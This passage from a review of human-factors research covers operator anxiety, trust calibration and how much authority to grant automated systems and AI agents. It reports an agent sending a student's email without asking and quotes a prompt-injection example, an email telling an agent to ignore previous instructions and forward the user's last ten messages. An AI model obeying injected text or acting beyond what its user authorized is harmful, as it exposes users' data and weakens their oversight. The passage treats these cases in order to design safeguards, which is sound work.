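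Behaviour is worth measuring because it affects how well the human and the machine work together, but the same action, such as repeatedly adjusting an automatic process, can have several causes. Hopko, Wang and Mehta (2022), in *Human Factors Considerations and Metrics in Shared Space Human-Robot Collaboration*, reviewed 61 papers and found that researchers had treated people's interventions as a sign of low trust in one case and of feeling unsafe in another. An anxious operator may also do nothing unusual, perhaps because the company forbids manual control or because there is nothing to hold on to.

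### When the robot sets the pace

*User Experience and Physiological Response in Human-Robot Collaboration* (Gervasi, Aliev and colleagues, 2022) combined questionnaires with bodily signals. At the Polytechnic of Turin, 42 people with an average age of 28 assembled a small mechanical part with a robot arm, which put each piece in place for the person to screw down.

Each person worked through 12 arrangements in random order. The arm moved at one of three speeds, and its workspace was either 30 or 40 centimetres from the person's chest. In half of the arrangements, the person pressed a button when ready for the arm to continue, and in the other half the arm continued by itself after a 25-second wait.

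After each trial, people filled in the Self-Assessment Manikin and rated statements such as "I felt uncomfortable with the robot". A wristband recorded their skin conductance and heartbeat. The table shows the statistically significant differences.

| Measure | Highest speed compared with lowest | Robot sets the pace compared with person |
|---|---|---|
| Pleasantness | Higher | Lower |
| Arousal | Higher | Higher |
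| Feeling of control | No clear difference | Lower |
| Discomfort | Higher | Higher |
| Skin conductance peaks | No clear difference | No clear difference |
| Heart rate variability | No clear difference | No clear difference |

The results in the right-hand column are close to what we would expect from anxiety. When the robot set the pace, people were more aroused, enjoyed the work less and felt less in control, and some reported more pressure and anxiety. The fastest arm also made people more aroused and somewhat less comfortable, but they enjoyed working with it more than with the slowest one, which bored them. The two effects would have looked alike in a study that measured only arousal.

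The experiment does not show whether people were bothered by losing control or by the deadline they had when the robot set the pace, since a deadline can be stressful whoever sets it. Reactor operators in the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's simulator also felt more rushed in some scenarios when they had limited time to object. A few people in Turin were glad to have one less button to press, while others finished early and disliked having to wait. Researchers could separate the two explanations by testing an arm that continues only when it detects that the person has finished, which would remove the deadline without giving back the button.

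The wristband provided little further evidence. Skin conductance peaks were larger at medium speed than at low speed, but did not differ significantly between low and high speed. The difference between low and medium speed also needs checking, because Gervasi and colleagues report the same three p-values for skin conductance as for the feeling of control, which may be a copying error. Bassi and colleagues cite the experiment as evidence that faster robots increase bodily signs of stress, which is more than these data support.

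### Speed, distance and predictability

Koppenborg and colleagues measured state anxiety in people working with an industrial robot in virtual reality. The robot moved at either 750 or 1,400 millimetres per second, along regular or erratic paths. Bassi and colleagues report that anxiety was higher at the higher speed. Erratic paths made people perform worse, but the reported rise in anxiety was associated with speed. This fits poorly with Sheridan's suggestion that people become anxious because they do not know what a machine will do next, although people also have less time to work that out when a robot moves fast.

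Other evidence supports him. In a virtual-reality experiment (Toyohashi University of Technology, 2026), people who had to avoid colliding with a mobile robot found its unpredictable movements unpleasant and emotionally arousing. The experiment used one robot in a simple space, and the team plans to test corridors with corners and several robots or pedestrians. Unpredictability may matter more when a robot is coming towards someone than when it is working beside them.

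The results for distance also depend on the setting. Gervasi and colleagues found that distance made no clear difference to discomfort, arousal or either bodily signal. In an earlier experiment by Arai and colleagues, people showed stronger skin responses and more fear when a robot worked 1 metre away than at 1.5 or 2 metres. Gervasi and colleagues point out that their robot was small. They also moved it by only 10 centimetres, which may have been too little to matter.

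Two other experiments reviewed by Bassi and colleagues concern authority more directly. Pollak and colleagues found that people were less stressed when they controlled a cobot manually than when it worked autonomously. Messeri and colleagues had people build a tower with a cobot, either directing the task or following the cobot's instructions. Those who followed instructions showed more signs of stress. This is one of the few cobot experiments to use the State-Trait Anxiety Inventory, but the result given in the review is based on heart rate variability.

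Much of the unease in these studies is probably fear of injury. Hopko and colleagues cite a survey in which manufacturing workers' main fear was that the robot would hit them. Someone riding in an automated car may have a similar fear. Operators also worry about harm to other people, or about having to answer for what the machine did, but people tightening screws beside a robot arm in an experiment have little reason to worry about either.

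### When automation is a relief

Handing a task to a machine can also reduce anxiety. Brun and Wioland interviewed operators at a food company that had introduced cobots. Their study was one of only two in the review by Bassi and colleagues that took place in a real workplace. Most of the operators felt less stress and physical discomfort and saw the cobots as a help. People interviewed at work may be reluctant to criticize their employer's new equipment, but these operators had used it in their own jobs. In a laboratory experiment by Mariscal and colleagues, people were about as stressed when a cobot handed them parts as when another person did.

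Whether a machine makes people more or less anxious depends partly on how they felt about doing the task without it. A person with type 1 diabetes who doses insulin by hand has to make a risky decision several times a day. Too much insulin can cause dangerously low blood sugar, including during sleep. An automated system that measures blood sugar and adjusts the dose could relieve the worry about low blood sugar but create a new one, that the sensor or the pump will fail. A single question about anxiety would combine the two worries, so researchers would need to ask about each separately, starting before the person hands over the dosing.

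The same applies to automated cars. Letting the computer drive might calm a nervous driver but keep a confident one ready to brake for the whole journey.

### Students and an agent that sends email

Research on AI agents has mostly been about trust and control. Pochampally, An and Chen (2026), in *Assistant or Actor*, had 20 computer science students at Virginia Tech do five everyday tasks with OpenClaw, an open-source agent that can read and write files, run commands and send messages. The version they used acted without asking for approval. After each task, the students rated it from 1 to 5 on seven measures. The averages for three of these appear here.

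| Task | Success | Trust | Wish to approve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find a tuition payment deadline | 4.80 | 3.90 | 2.85 |
| Write and send an email to a professor | 3.70 | 3.10 | 4.65 |
| Compare three internship offers | 4.70 | 3.95 | 2.50 |
| Plan a two-day schedule | 4.30 | 3.85 | 2.55 |
| Check an assignment before submission | 4.80 | 3.80 | 2.40 |

The email task produced the lowest trust and by far the strongest wish to approve what the agent did. All 20 students mentioned that the agent had sent the message without asking, and 18 wanted a preview, though most thought the email was adequate or good. Pochampally and colleagues call this "delegation regret", which is regret that an agent went beyond what the user would have authorized, not that it made an error.

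But the students had been instructed to have the agent *send* the email. One said they had told it to do so and still thought a person should review the message first. They had authorized the action in advance, but after seeing how it went, they wanted a second decision once the text was written. This suggests that people can ask for an email to be sent without meaning to give up the final say over its wording. It is less clear that the agent exceeded its authority.

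The researchers also did not measure regret directly. They inferred it from comments, and the form encouraged criticism by asking for the most confusing or risky part of each task. Someone may strongly want to be asked next time without regretting what happened this time. The students also considered the email the least successful of the five tasks, so dissatisfaction with the result could explain some of the drop in trust. Everyone did the tasks in the same order, with the email second.

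Pochampally and colleagues suggest that trust fell because an email can't be undone and other people see it, not just because the stakes were high. They designed the assignment check to have the highest stakes, yet few students wanted to approve it. However, the agent only reported which file to submit and whether anything was missing, without submitting anything. The results fit a simpler explanation, that students were relaxed about advice but wanted control over actions. The researchers acknowledge that they can't separate these explanations, because the two tasks differed in several ways.

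The schedule task slightly complicates the simpler explanation. The group had little wish to approve that task, but eight students were surprised to find that the agent had saved the schedule as a file. People may not know which actions they want to control until an agent has taken one.

The clearest sign of operator anxiety came from a student who said after the session, "It was scary to see it send out emails on my behalf". The student was using a test account and invented documents, so nobody's reputation was at risk. Pochampally and colleagues argue that real consequences would make the reaction stronger. That is plausible, but one remark is not enough to estimate how many people feel this way.

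### What 289 adults would delegate

Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026), in *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, asked a larger and more varied group about tasks they might hand over. The researchers wrote 45 scenarios in nine areas of life, from travel to mental health. Each of 289 US adults judged one randomly chosen scenario from each area, for 2,601 judgments in all.

If an AI system could do the whole task, respondents wanted it to do "a lot" or all of it in 41% of cases and none of it in 16%. They were most willing to delegate travel and communication and least willing to delegate mental health and emotional support, where 32% wanted no AI involvement. On average, they trusted an AI agent (3.02 out of 5) less than a human worker (3.41) or a team of both (3.43).

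Respondents who wanted some AI involvement also described in their own words how it should work. Some wanted the AI to do most of a task but leave the important decisions to them. One respondent would let it find appointment times but wanted it to ask before confirming one. Wheeler and colleagues call this "bounded autonomy" and say participants often favoured it.

Of the 2,156 comments the researchers could classify, 48% asked the AI to carry out a task itself and 66% asked it to help or work alongside the person; some did both. Only 8.8% explicitly kept a right to review, approve, override or make the final decision, so the count doesn't establish that most people insist on the final word. It may understate how many want that right, because the question was about how the AI should do the task, and some people may have taken their own authority for granted. A direct question about who should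 approve the result would have provided better evidence.

Communication was one of the areas that survey respondents most wanted to automate, with 25% choosing to hand over the entire task, while the Virginia Tech students disliked having an agent send an email. These findings are compatible, because someone may want an AI to write and send a message but still want to read it first. The survey respondents were also imagining an agent, whereas the students had just watched one act. The high approval rates among users of coding agents suggest that people who want to be asked may still not read the question carefully.

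Wheeler and colleagues did ask about two worries, though neither is quite operator anxiety. People who feared that automation would make their lives less fulfilling wanted slightly less of it. Concern about privacy made no clear difference once the researchers accounted for trust and other factors.

### Trust is not a substitute

Researchers measure anxiety much less often than trust or workload. Bassi and colleagues reviewed 46 cobot studies, more than half of which used a standard workload questionnaire. Seven set out to measure anxiety, but only three of those used a questionnaire designed for it. The other four inferred it from measurements of the brain, heart or skin.

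Hopko and colleagues appear to have found more, counting anxiety in 15 of their 61 papers and trust in 20. But they grouped anxiety with psychological stress because researchers used the same questionnaires for both. Only three papers used either the State-Trait Anxiety Inventory or the Robot Anxiety Scale, and Bassi and colleagues may have counted some of these too. The Army aviators' handoff experiment and the sense-of-agency experiments did not measure anxiety.

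Trust scores cannot substitute for measures of anxiety, because a person can think a machine is probably right and still be anxious about the small chance that it is wrong. The Virginia Tech students rated the agent's check of their assignment a success and trusted it about as much as they trusted the schedule. But they said they would still check the files themselves, because the consequences of submitting the wrong one would be too serious.

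### Whether anxiety fades

In the Turin study, people became calmer over the 12 trials. Their arousal and discomfort fell, their feeling of control rose and their skin conductance peaks became smaller. The arrangements came in random order, so the later trials were not systematically easier. Some people said they preferred a slow arm at first and a faster one once they knew how it moved, which suggests that learning to predict its movements helped.

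Boredom is another possible explanation, since pleasantness also seemed to decline slightly. Heart rate variability showed no trend, and Gervasi and colleagues describe this part of their analysis as preliminary. The session lasted about 90 minutes, which is long enough to get used to a robot arm, a wristband and a laboratory, but too short to show how someone would feel after six months or after the arm's first serious mistake. Bassi and colleagues list short duration as a limitation of 19 of their 46 studies.

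In the survey, people who had already used AI for a particular task wanted more of it automated, even after Wheeler and colleagues accounted for trust and several other factors. Familiarity may have reassured them, but people who were uneasy about using AI for a task were also less likely to have tried it. Researchers would have to follow the same people over time to separate these two explanations.

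### From students to professional operators

Only 61 of the 1,031 participants in the studies that Bassi and colleagues reviewed were identified as workers. At least 436 were students or researchers, and the studies did not give an occupation for most of the rest. The participants in the papers that Hopko and colleagues reviewed had an average age of about 27, compared with nearly 45 for US machinery manufacturing workers. Wheeler and colleagues surveyed adults of many ages but included only people who had used AI, and 62% of them had a positive attitude towards it.

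Professional operators could be less anxious than these volunteers because they have training and know the machine. More than a quarter of the people in Turin had never heard of collaborative robots before the experiment. Plant operators could also be more anxious, because they have to work with the machine the next day and may face an inquiry if it fails, while a volunteer can go home after an hour. So the studies do not show whether their results are too high or too low for professionals.

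Comparisons within the same group of people are more likely to carry over to licensed operators than average scores. Operators might well rate their wish to approve an email far from 4.65, but they could still be more uneasy when a machine sets the pace than when they set it themselves. Researchers could test this in the simulators they already use to study nuclear crews by having the crews fill in a state anxiety questionnaire after each scenario.

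## How anxiety changes the use of automation, and what eases it

An operator who is uneasy about a machine can refuse to use it, switch it off, check everything it does or override it. This may be sensible if the machine is about to do harm, but if the machine is right, the operator loses some of its help and gains nothing. Most research on these choices measures trust instead of anxiety, so it shows how people treat a machine they doubt but not how anxious they are.

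### Use, misuse and disuse

In 1997, Parasuraman and Riley distinguished four ways people treat automation. Use is the operator's decision to switch it on or off. Misuse is relying on it too much, and disuse is neglecting or underusing it. Abuse occurs when designers or managers automate a job without due regard for the effect on people's performance, and it can lead operators to both misuse and disuse.

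Lee and See's *Trust in automation* gives examples of the two operator errors. When the cruise ship Royal Majesty's automated navigation system malfunctioned, the crew failed to intervene, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. In some paper mills, by contrast, operators rejected automated controllers that could have helped them.

According to Parasuraman and Riley, false alarms are a common cause of disuse, often because designers forget how rare the danger is. The leak detector in the earlier example raised 999 false alarms for every 99 real ones. An operator who learned to ignore it would be right to ignore about nine alarms in ten, but would also miss the 99 real leaks.

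Disuse can also have causes unrelated to doubt. *Operators' automation usage decisions and the sources of misuse and disuse* (2002) points out that operators may not notice they have a choice, or may misjudge how useful the machine would be.

Excessive checking is harder to classify, because the operator does use the machine but gets little from it. One participant in *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents* (2025) would plan a trip by hand first and then compare the result with the AI agent's plan, because "I still don't trust it completely". That might produce a better trip, but it wouldn't save any planning. The bank analyst who recalculated the computer's figures by hand didn't save any work either.

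Dizon, Sta. Maria and colleagues (2026), in *Delegating or Doing?*, gave 73 undergraduates 16 tasks on a website, such as editing posts and deleting users. Some worked by hand, and others could ask an AI assistant to do the tasks. Those with the assistant clicked and scrolled less but did not finish significantly faster. Their times included phrasing the request, waiting for the assistant and checking the result. Checking may have offset some of the time the assistant saved, but the experiment can't show how much.

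### Trust in the machine and confidence in oneself

Someone who distrusts a machine still has to decide whether they could do better. Lee (1992), in *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation*, studied this choice in a simulated pasteurization plant, which heats a liquid to kill bacteria. Operators could switch parts of the plant between manual control and three automatic controllers. Over four experiments, Lee introduced brief and lasting faults and had operators rate their trust in the controllers and their confidence in their own manual control.

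After a fault, operators' trust fell over several trials rather than all at once. According to Lee and See's summary of Lee's work with Neville Moray, operators preferred manual control when they trusted themselves more than the machine, and automatic control when they trusted the machine more.

Lee also fitted a statistical model based on trust, self-confidence and each person's general bias. It explained an estimated 60.9% to 86.5% of the variation in how much people used the controllers. Part of this close fit comes from the personal biases, which matched people's general attitudes towards automation. The model also used earlier values to explain later ones, and people tend to stay with whatever they are already doing. The fit therefore doesn't show that raising someone's trust by a given amount would change their choice.

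In the fourth experiment, operators monitored controllers more often when they distrusted them. Some patterns of monitoring were associated with poor performance, so more frequent monitoring was not always more effective.

Gao and Lee (2006), in *Extending the Decision Field Theory to Model Operators' Reliance on Automation*, turned the comparison into a model of how the choice develops over time. At each step, trust moves a fraction *s* of the way towards what the operator currently believes about the machine's ability:

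new trust = (1 − *s*) × old trust + *s* × believed ability

Self-confidence follows the same rule as trust, and both also fluctuate at random. In simplified form, the operator chooses automatic control when trust exceeds self-confidence by more than a threshold, and manual control when self-confidence exceeds trust by more than the same threshold.

Suppose, with invented values on a scale from 0 to 1, that *s* is 0.2, the threshold is 0.05, self-confidence stays at 0.7 and trust starts at 0.9. A fault lowers the believed ability to 0.4. Trust then falls to 0.80, 0.72, 0.66 and 0.60, and the operator takes over at the fourth step.

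An engineer now repairs the machine, raising its true ability to 0.95. But when a machine carries out actions, operators can often judge it only while it is running, and this one is off. In the model, the operator's belief drifts back to their first impression of the machine. If that was 0.7, trust also settles at 0.7, below the 0.75 needed to switch back. Unless a random fluctuation prompts another try, the operator will keep working by hand even though the machine would do better.

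People's confidence in themselves can be as misplaced as their trust in automation. Lee and See describe an experiment in which people had more confidence in themselves than in an automatic system that copied their behaviour and performed exactly as well. Drivers also lost more trust in a faulty navigation aid when they knew the city than when they didn't.

The comparison suggests that anxiety can push people in either direction. People who worry about the machine tend to prefer manual control, while those who worry about their own skill tend to prefer the machine, even when it is unreliable. The pilot of Asiana 214, who dreaded judging a descent by eye, might well have welcomed any system that could do it for him. Doubting both is probably the most uncomfortable. Drivers' workload rose when they had little trust in automated hazard signs and little confidence in themselves.

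### Calibrated trust

Trust is calibrated when it matches how well the machine performs. In Lee and See's terms, overtrust is trust that exceeds the machine's capability, which leads to misuse, and distrust is trust that falls short of it, which leads to disuse. Designers should therefore aim for "appropriate trust not greater trust".

They add that trust has good *resolution* if it changes noticeably when the machine's capability does, and good *specificity* if it differs between the machine's functions or between one moment and the next. A user whose agent writes good summaries but often picks the wrong recipient should check the address line and skim the rest. If the user trusted the agent moderately on everything, they would check the summaries too much and the addresses too little.

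People adjust their trust in automation to some extent without help. In the pasteurization experiments, a fault in one automatic controller did not reduce trust in similar controllers that worked independently. A small fault with unpredictable results damaged trust more than a large but constant one, apparently because operators could work out how to compensate for the constant fault.

People also calibrate their trust in a machine poorly in other ways. They tend to base it on the machine's worst behaviour, and a bad start has a lasting effect even if the machine improves. Muir and Moray's *Trust in automation. Part II. Experimental studies of trust and human intervention* (1996) reports that any sign of incompetence reduced operators' trust, even one that did not affect the plant's overall performance.

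Some of these findings may depend on the setting. Muir and Moray found that trust began as faith in the machine and only later was based on its dependability and predictability. Lee, Yamani and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting human-machine trust*, repeated the study with undergraduates and did not find that faith was the best predictor of trust. There is more support for the broader conclusion that trust follows the machine's behaviour. In *A Meta-Analysis of Factors Influencing the Development of Trust in Automation* (2016), trust had an average correlation of 0.41 with characteristics of the automation and 0.16 with characteristics of the person.

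### Warranted and unwarranted anxiety

Anxiety about a machine is warranted when it is a response to a real fault, a gap in the operator's understanding, or an action that can't be undone. It is unwarranted when the machine is working well and a mistake would be easy to correct. The difference depends on the consequences of an error as well as the machine's reliability. If a machine errs once in 1,000 actions, its operator has little reason to worry about how it lays out a report, but should worry if it could delete the only copy.

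Warranted anxiety can be useful even before a person can explain it. Lee and See describe a gambling experiment in which healthy people began to sweat slightly before risky choices, and to avoid those choices, before they recognized the risk. Patients with damage to part of the prefrontal cortex could still reason but did not show this response to a large loss, and they went on to do badly. However, the healthy players had learned from repeated wins and losses, and someone who has used a machine for an hour has much less experience behind their unease.

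General suspicion of automation is less useful than unease about the things that warrant it. In one experiment, people who were more inclined to rely on automation detected 53.4% of its failures, while people who were less inclined detected 18.7%. Lee and See suggest that trusting people may adjust their trust more readily to the particular machine they are using, but say this needs further study.

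A designer can make a system less safe by easing warranted anxiety along with unwarranted anxiety. Suppose an agent writes 1,000 messages, 10 of which contain a serious mistake, and its user feels uneasy about eight of the bad messages and 102 of the good ones. The user spends a minute reading each of these 110 messages and catches the eight mistakes. If a soothing voice or a polished design halves the number of messages in each group that worry the user, the user will read 55 and catch four mistakes. That saves 55 minutes but lets four more mistakes through. If the design instead relieves only the unwarranted worries, for example by showing that a message goes to the user's own address, the user could save up to 102 minutes and still catch all eight mistakes.

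So even when a remedy makes people feel better, it matters whether it gives them more control over what happens or only the feeling of control.

### A small power to adjust

The best-tested remedy is to let people change the machine's output. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016) asked people to predict how real high-school students had ranked on a mathematics test, given nine facts about each student, and paid them more for accurate forecasts. Participants could use their own judgment or a statistical model that they knew was off by an average of 17.5 percentiles. Some could adjust the model's forecasts if they chose it, and others had to accept them unchanged.

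| Experiment | Changes allowed | Share who chose the model |
|---|---|---|
| First, in a laboratory | None | 32% |
| | Any change to 10 of the 20 forecasts | 73% |
| | Up to 10 percentiles on every forecast | 76% |
| Second, online | None | 47% |
| | Up to 10 percentiles | 71% |
| | Up to 5 percentiles | 71% |
| | Up to 2 percentiles | 68% |

People were far more willing to use the model if they could adjust its forecasts, but they hardly cared how large an adjustment they were allowed. Those allowed to adjust forecasts by up to 2 percentiles moved them by only 1.3 on average, which could make little difference to a typical error of 17.5, so the benefit was mostly the feeling of control.

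Letting people adjust the model's forecasts still helped, because the model was more accurate than they were. In a third experiment by Dietvorst and colleagues, 818 participants made two rounds of forecasts. In the second round, people who used their own judgment had an average error of 24.5 percentiles. The average error was 18.2 for those who used the model unchanged, 17.9 for those who could change its forecasts by up to 10 percentiles, and 20.3 for those who could change them without limit. Unlimited freedom led people to override the model when it was closer to the truth. Participants had chosen among these methods, so the groups may have differed in skill, but people randomly assigned to be offered limited changes also did better than those offered unlimited changes.

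A little freedom also improved people's opinion of the model. Of those who could change its forecasts in the first round, 30% chose to use it unchanged in the second, compared with 12% of those who couldn't. (People in the second group had made no forecasts of their own, so they had not seen how large their own errors would be.)

None of these experiments measured anxiety, and the effect also occurs with human forecasters. When people could adjust another person's forecasts, the share who used them rose from 21% to 41%. Perhaps people just dislike committing in advance to accept mistakes, whether a person or a machine makes them.

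A narrow limit on operators' adjustments is a bad idea when the operator knows something the machine doesn't, as Dietvorst and colleagues acknowledge. A plant operator who knows that a maintenance crew has opened a pipe needs to stop the valve from closing, which a 2% adjustment wouldn't allow. A company might also offer a token adjustment to win its operators' cooperation and later treat the result as their doing, which would increase their responsibility much more than their control.

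### Preview and undo

A preview of the machine's next action gives real control if the person can understand the preview and has time to stop the action. Pochampally and colleagues have proposed previews, but not tested them, as a remedy for the delegation regret that students felt after an agent sent an email. They suggest building prototypes and comparing agents that ask for different amounts of confirmation.

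The experiment by Hossain and colleagues is closer to a test. People approved fewer harmful requests when the preview stated the combined effect of the agent's steps. They therefore had more control in practice, but it is unknown whether they also felt calmer.

Showing people more about the machine does not reliably help. Information about a robot's intentions made no clear difference to people's sense of control in the French experiment, and the results for transparent displays in the Army handoff study were contradictory. A display can also make advice more convincing without helping people judge it. Lee and See cite research in which pilots became more likely to follow advice blindly when it came with detailed pictures. A more promising display varied the brightness of its information according to how reliable each source was, and people gave the reliable sources more weight.

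Undo reduces the loss from a wrong action. In the irreversible version of the valve example, a false action caused as much loss as a missed one, so the machine should act without asking only if the probability of a leak was above 50%. If undoing a false action cut the loss from 100 to 10, the threshold would fall to 9%. But if the operator noticed only half of the false actions in time to undo them, the average loss would be 55 and the threshold 35%. An undo button therefore gives less control than it seems to when mistakes are hard to spot, as with a bad repair to drilling data.

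There is little evidence that people decide what to delegate based on whether they can undo it. Dizon and colleagues found no significant relationship between the type of task and whether students gave it to the assistant, so there was no sign that students kept deletions for themselves. But the posts and users belonged to a test website, and students might have been more careful with their own files.

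About half of the variation in how much the students used the assistant was between individuals. A confirmation that reassures one user could easily annoy another. Designers could let users decide when the agent should ask, but in Yan's study the people who wrote such rules in advance then blocked fewer unrequested actions, even though they had more formal control.

### Gradual exposure and training on failures

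Operators who avoid a machine can't learn that it works, so some exposure is necessary. But exposure alone can backfire. In earlier experiments by Dietvorst and colleagues, most people were willing to rely on an algorithm before they had seen it perform. After seeing it make mistakes, they were much more likely to choose a human's forecasts, even if they had also seen the algorithm do better than the human.

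Lee and See report that trust holds up better if a system is reliable at first and then declines than if it starts out unreliable and improves. A trainer who wants calm operators might therefore begin with the easiest cases. But operators who have seen only easy cases will tend to overestimate the system, so their calm will be least justified when they meet a hard one.

Gao and Lee distinguish automation whose performance operators can see at any time from automation they can judge only while using it. This suggests a gentler form of exposure, in which a display shows what the automatic controller would have done while the operator runs the plant by hand. Operators could compare the controller's choices with their own for a few weeks without giving up control, and would see its mistakes before they could do harm. This exposure gives people real control as long as they can still decline to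 hand over the work.

Training on failures has better support, because it can correct both too much trust and too little. Pilots who knew that a display predicting aircraft movements was not fully reliable divided their attention sensibly between it and the raw data. Training also helped air traffic controllers match their trust in a decision aid to how well it worked in different situations. People will even rely on a faulty machine if they know about the fault beforehand. Manzey and colleagues reported that people who never see an aid fail in training check it too little.

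Telling people how often a machine is wrong isn't enough. Everyone in the forecasting experiments knew the model's average error, but in the laboratory only 32% would accept its forecasts without changes. An average doesn't show which forecasts to doubt, but an operator who has practised with particular faults knows what to look for and what to do next.

Practicing a task can also sharpen people's attention. In a flight simulation described by Lee and See, people who took over engine monitoring from the computer for 10 minutes were substantially better at detecting failures after the automation resumed. Such practice gives operators real control, since it changes what they can do in an emergency, and it might relieve worry about their own skill as well as about the machine.

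### A say in introducing the machine

Giving operators a say in whether and how a company introduces a system is the least tested of these remedies. Parasuraman and Riley argue that automating a job without regard for its operators promotes disuse, but this doesn't show that consulting them would prevent it. In the third forecasting experiment, people who had to use the model unchanged were less satisfied than those who could alter it. But the experiment only concerned how people made ten forecasts, and didn't test giving them a say in whether a machine should take over part of their job.

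A proper test would compare similar workplaces that introduced the same system, some with their operators' involvement and some without, and would measure anxiety, use and errors for months afterwards. It would also have to record what the operators were able to change. Workers at Volvo's Kalmar plant asked to hear about quality problems from a foreman instead of a red light. A meeting about the light would have given them real control only if management was still willing to remove it.

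## How much authority to give AI agents

The F-16's Auto GCAS can only roll the aircraft level and pull up. Its engineers could therefore estimate how much harm each kind of mistake would do, test the same recovery many times and show pilots what to expect. An AI agent with access to a company's files, email and command line can do far more things than anyone could list or test.

### Which lessons carry over

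Of the research on automated systems, the findings about people carry over best to AI agents, along with the method of comparing the expected losses from acting, asking and refraining. Someone who supervises an agent has the same limited attention as someone who supervises a reactor, and loses skills through disuse in the same way.

The numbers are much harder to estimate for AI agents, partly because an agent's actions are open-ended. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model the company trained for long-running tasks. During limited internal use, the model failed in ways OpenAI's tests had not covered, and the company paused access. It restored limited access after writing new tests, monitoring whole sequences of actions, and giving users more visibility and control. OpenAI also points out that persistence gives a model more opportunities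 to do something unwanted. If an agent oversteps once in 10,000 actions, a task of ten actions has a 0.1% chance of including an overstep, while a task of 1,000 actions has a 9.5% chance.

An agent's tasks also vary, so a good record on one is weak evidence of how it will do on the next. In *Agentic AI Autonomy Assessment* (2026), Trumpler, Furlan de Assis and colleagues had agents play the beer distribution game, a simulation in which the companies in a supply chain order stock from one another. Overall, autonomy was only weakly linked to costs, but more autonomy helped the companies furthest from the customer and harmed those nearest. If the right amount of autonomy differs between positions in one simple game, a company is unlikely to find a single level that suits all its departments.

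Older automation rarely has to interpret its operator's instructions. A pilot can enter the wrong altitude, but 29,000 feet has only one meaning. An AI agent has to interpret ordinary sentences, and some of them may come from strangers. In a prompt injection attack, someone hides instructions in material the agent will read. Anthropic gives the example of an email containing a command to ignore previous instructions and forward the user's last ten messages. An autopilot has no equivalent weakness because it doesn't take instructions from its surroundings.

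Finally, the supervisor may be unable to judge the work. Bainbridge saw this problem in 1983, and it gets worse as agents take on work their users could not do. But checking an answer can be much easier than producing it. Anthropic reports that Claude worked largely by itself for 11 days to write the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. A program checks every step of such a proof, so nobody had to follow all 11 days. People still have to confirm that it proves the right theorem.

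*Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) includes verifiability among the features of a task that should determine how to delegate it. The paper gives open-ended research as an example of work that is hard to verify, and which therefore calls for either an agent that has earned a lot of trust or expensive human checking. Most office work lies in between. A user can quickly check the total of an expense claim, but not whether a market report has left out the most important competitor.

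### Granting authority one action at a time

One agent can take both harmless and dangerous actions within the same minute, so a single level of authority for the whole agent is too crude. A designer can instead set a limit for each kind of action.

*Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (Safin and Balta, 2026) combines the five user roles proposed by Feng and colleagues with five levels of what an agent can reach and affect. At the lowest level, the agent only reasons about text it is given. The next two levels add safe local tools and then permission to read outside sources. At the fourth level, the agent can also make changes that are easy to undo, such as drafts and pending records, and at the fifth it can make changes that are hard to undo, such as payments and official filings.

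Their most useful point is that whether an action can be undone depends on the action itself, whoever authorizes it. A manager's signature doesn't make a payment any easier to recover. A designer can't treat approval as evidence of reversibility, or the other way around, because approval can reduce the chance of a mistake and reversibility reduces the harm it does.

Besides reversibility, a designer should consider who will see the action, how much it can affect, and what an error would cost. These features often go together, but not always:

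- A deleted file is easy to restore if there is a backup, and nobody outside the company need ever know about it.
- An email to a customer may be trivial, but the sender can't make the customer forget it.
- The same command can rename one file or every file on a shared drive.
- A wrong figure in a draft costs almost nothing, whereas the same figure in a tax return could lead to a fine.

Some products already let users grant authority this way. According to Anthropic, users of its Claude apps can set each action to "always allow", "needs approval" or "block". A user might always let the agent read their calendar but require approval before it sends an invitation.

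A designer also has to decide what makes the agent stop and ask. Safin and Balta distinguish checkpoints, where the agent always pauses at the same step, from escalation, where it pauses when it judges that it shouldn't continue alone. Checkpoints suit steps known in advance to be risky. Escalation demands less of the user's attention, but it works only if the agent recognizes when it is uncertain. Anthropic found that Claude checks in about twice as often on complex tasks as on simple ones, while users interrupt it only slightly more often. That is encouraging, although it doesn't show that the agent asks about the right things.

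### An office agent

An office agent might be allowed to read files freely, required to ask before it sends a message, and forbidden to move money. The formulas from the valve example show when these three rules make sense. All the values are invented. Asking adds 1 to the loss, and the user approves 97% of right actions and refuses 70% of wrong ones. The last three columns give the expected loss if the agent acts, asks or refrains.

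| Action | Chance it is right | Harm if missed | Harm if wrong | Acts | Asks | Refrains |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read a file | 90% | 5 | 0.1 | **0.01** | 1.1 | 4.5 |
| Send a message | 95% | 10 | 200 | 10 | **4.3** | 9.5 |
| Make a payment | 99% | 10 | 20,000 | 200 | 61 | **9.9** |

The agent is right about payments more often than about anything else, but it should still never make one. A wrong payment would be disastrous, while a missed one does little harm because the user can pay the invoice by hand. Asking the user to approve each payment would be better than banning payments only if the user refused about 96% of the wrong ones.

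The rule for messages also depends on how much attention the user pays. If the user refused only 14% of wrong messages, as the professional testers did with dangerous commands, asking would lead to a loss of 9.9. The agent would then do slightly better to leave drafts and never send anything.

Suppose the user asks this agent to deal with an overdue invoice. It searches the files, finds the invoice and the contract, and notices that the supplier has charged for 12 chairs instead of 10. It drafts an email asking for a correction and shows the user the recipient, the text, the invoice and the contract. The user approves the email. When the corrected invoice arrives, the agent puts it in a folder for the user to pay. The user decides whether to send the email and whether to pay the invoice, but doesn't review the agent's file searches, of which there may be forty.

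The three rules have more gaps than they appear to. Saving a file in a folder that clients can open is a way of sending a message, and so is a calendar invitation. Marking an invoice as "approved" in the accounting system may cause the bank to pay it. Each rule therefore has to cover every action with the relevant effect, not just one button or program.

Letting the agent read files freely is also riskier than it appears in the table. A file can contain a prompt injection, and the agent can include what it has read in later messages. The approval rule for messages protects against both, but only if the user notices an odd recipient or attachment. It would be safer to block the agent's access to payroll and medical records, since it doesn't need them to follow up on an invoice.

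The company should also enforce the ban on payments by giving the agent no access to the bank, rather than relying only on an instruction such as "never move money". An agent can misread an instruction, and an attacker can try to override it. For this reason, Anthropic recommends defences at every level and advises customers to think carefully about which tools and data they provide.

### When agents delegate to other agents

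An agent can also hand part of its work to another agent, which may pass some of it on. *Intelligent AI Delegation*, by Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind, treats this as a transfer of authority and responsibility as well as work. The paper takes many of its ideas from research on human organizations.

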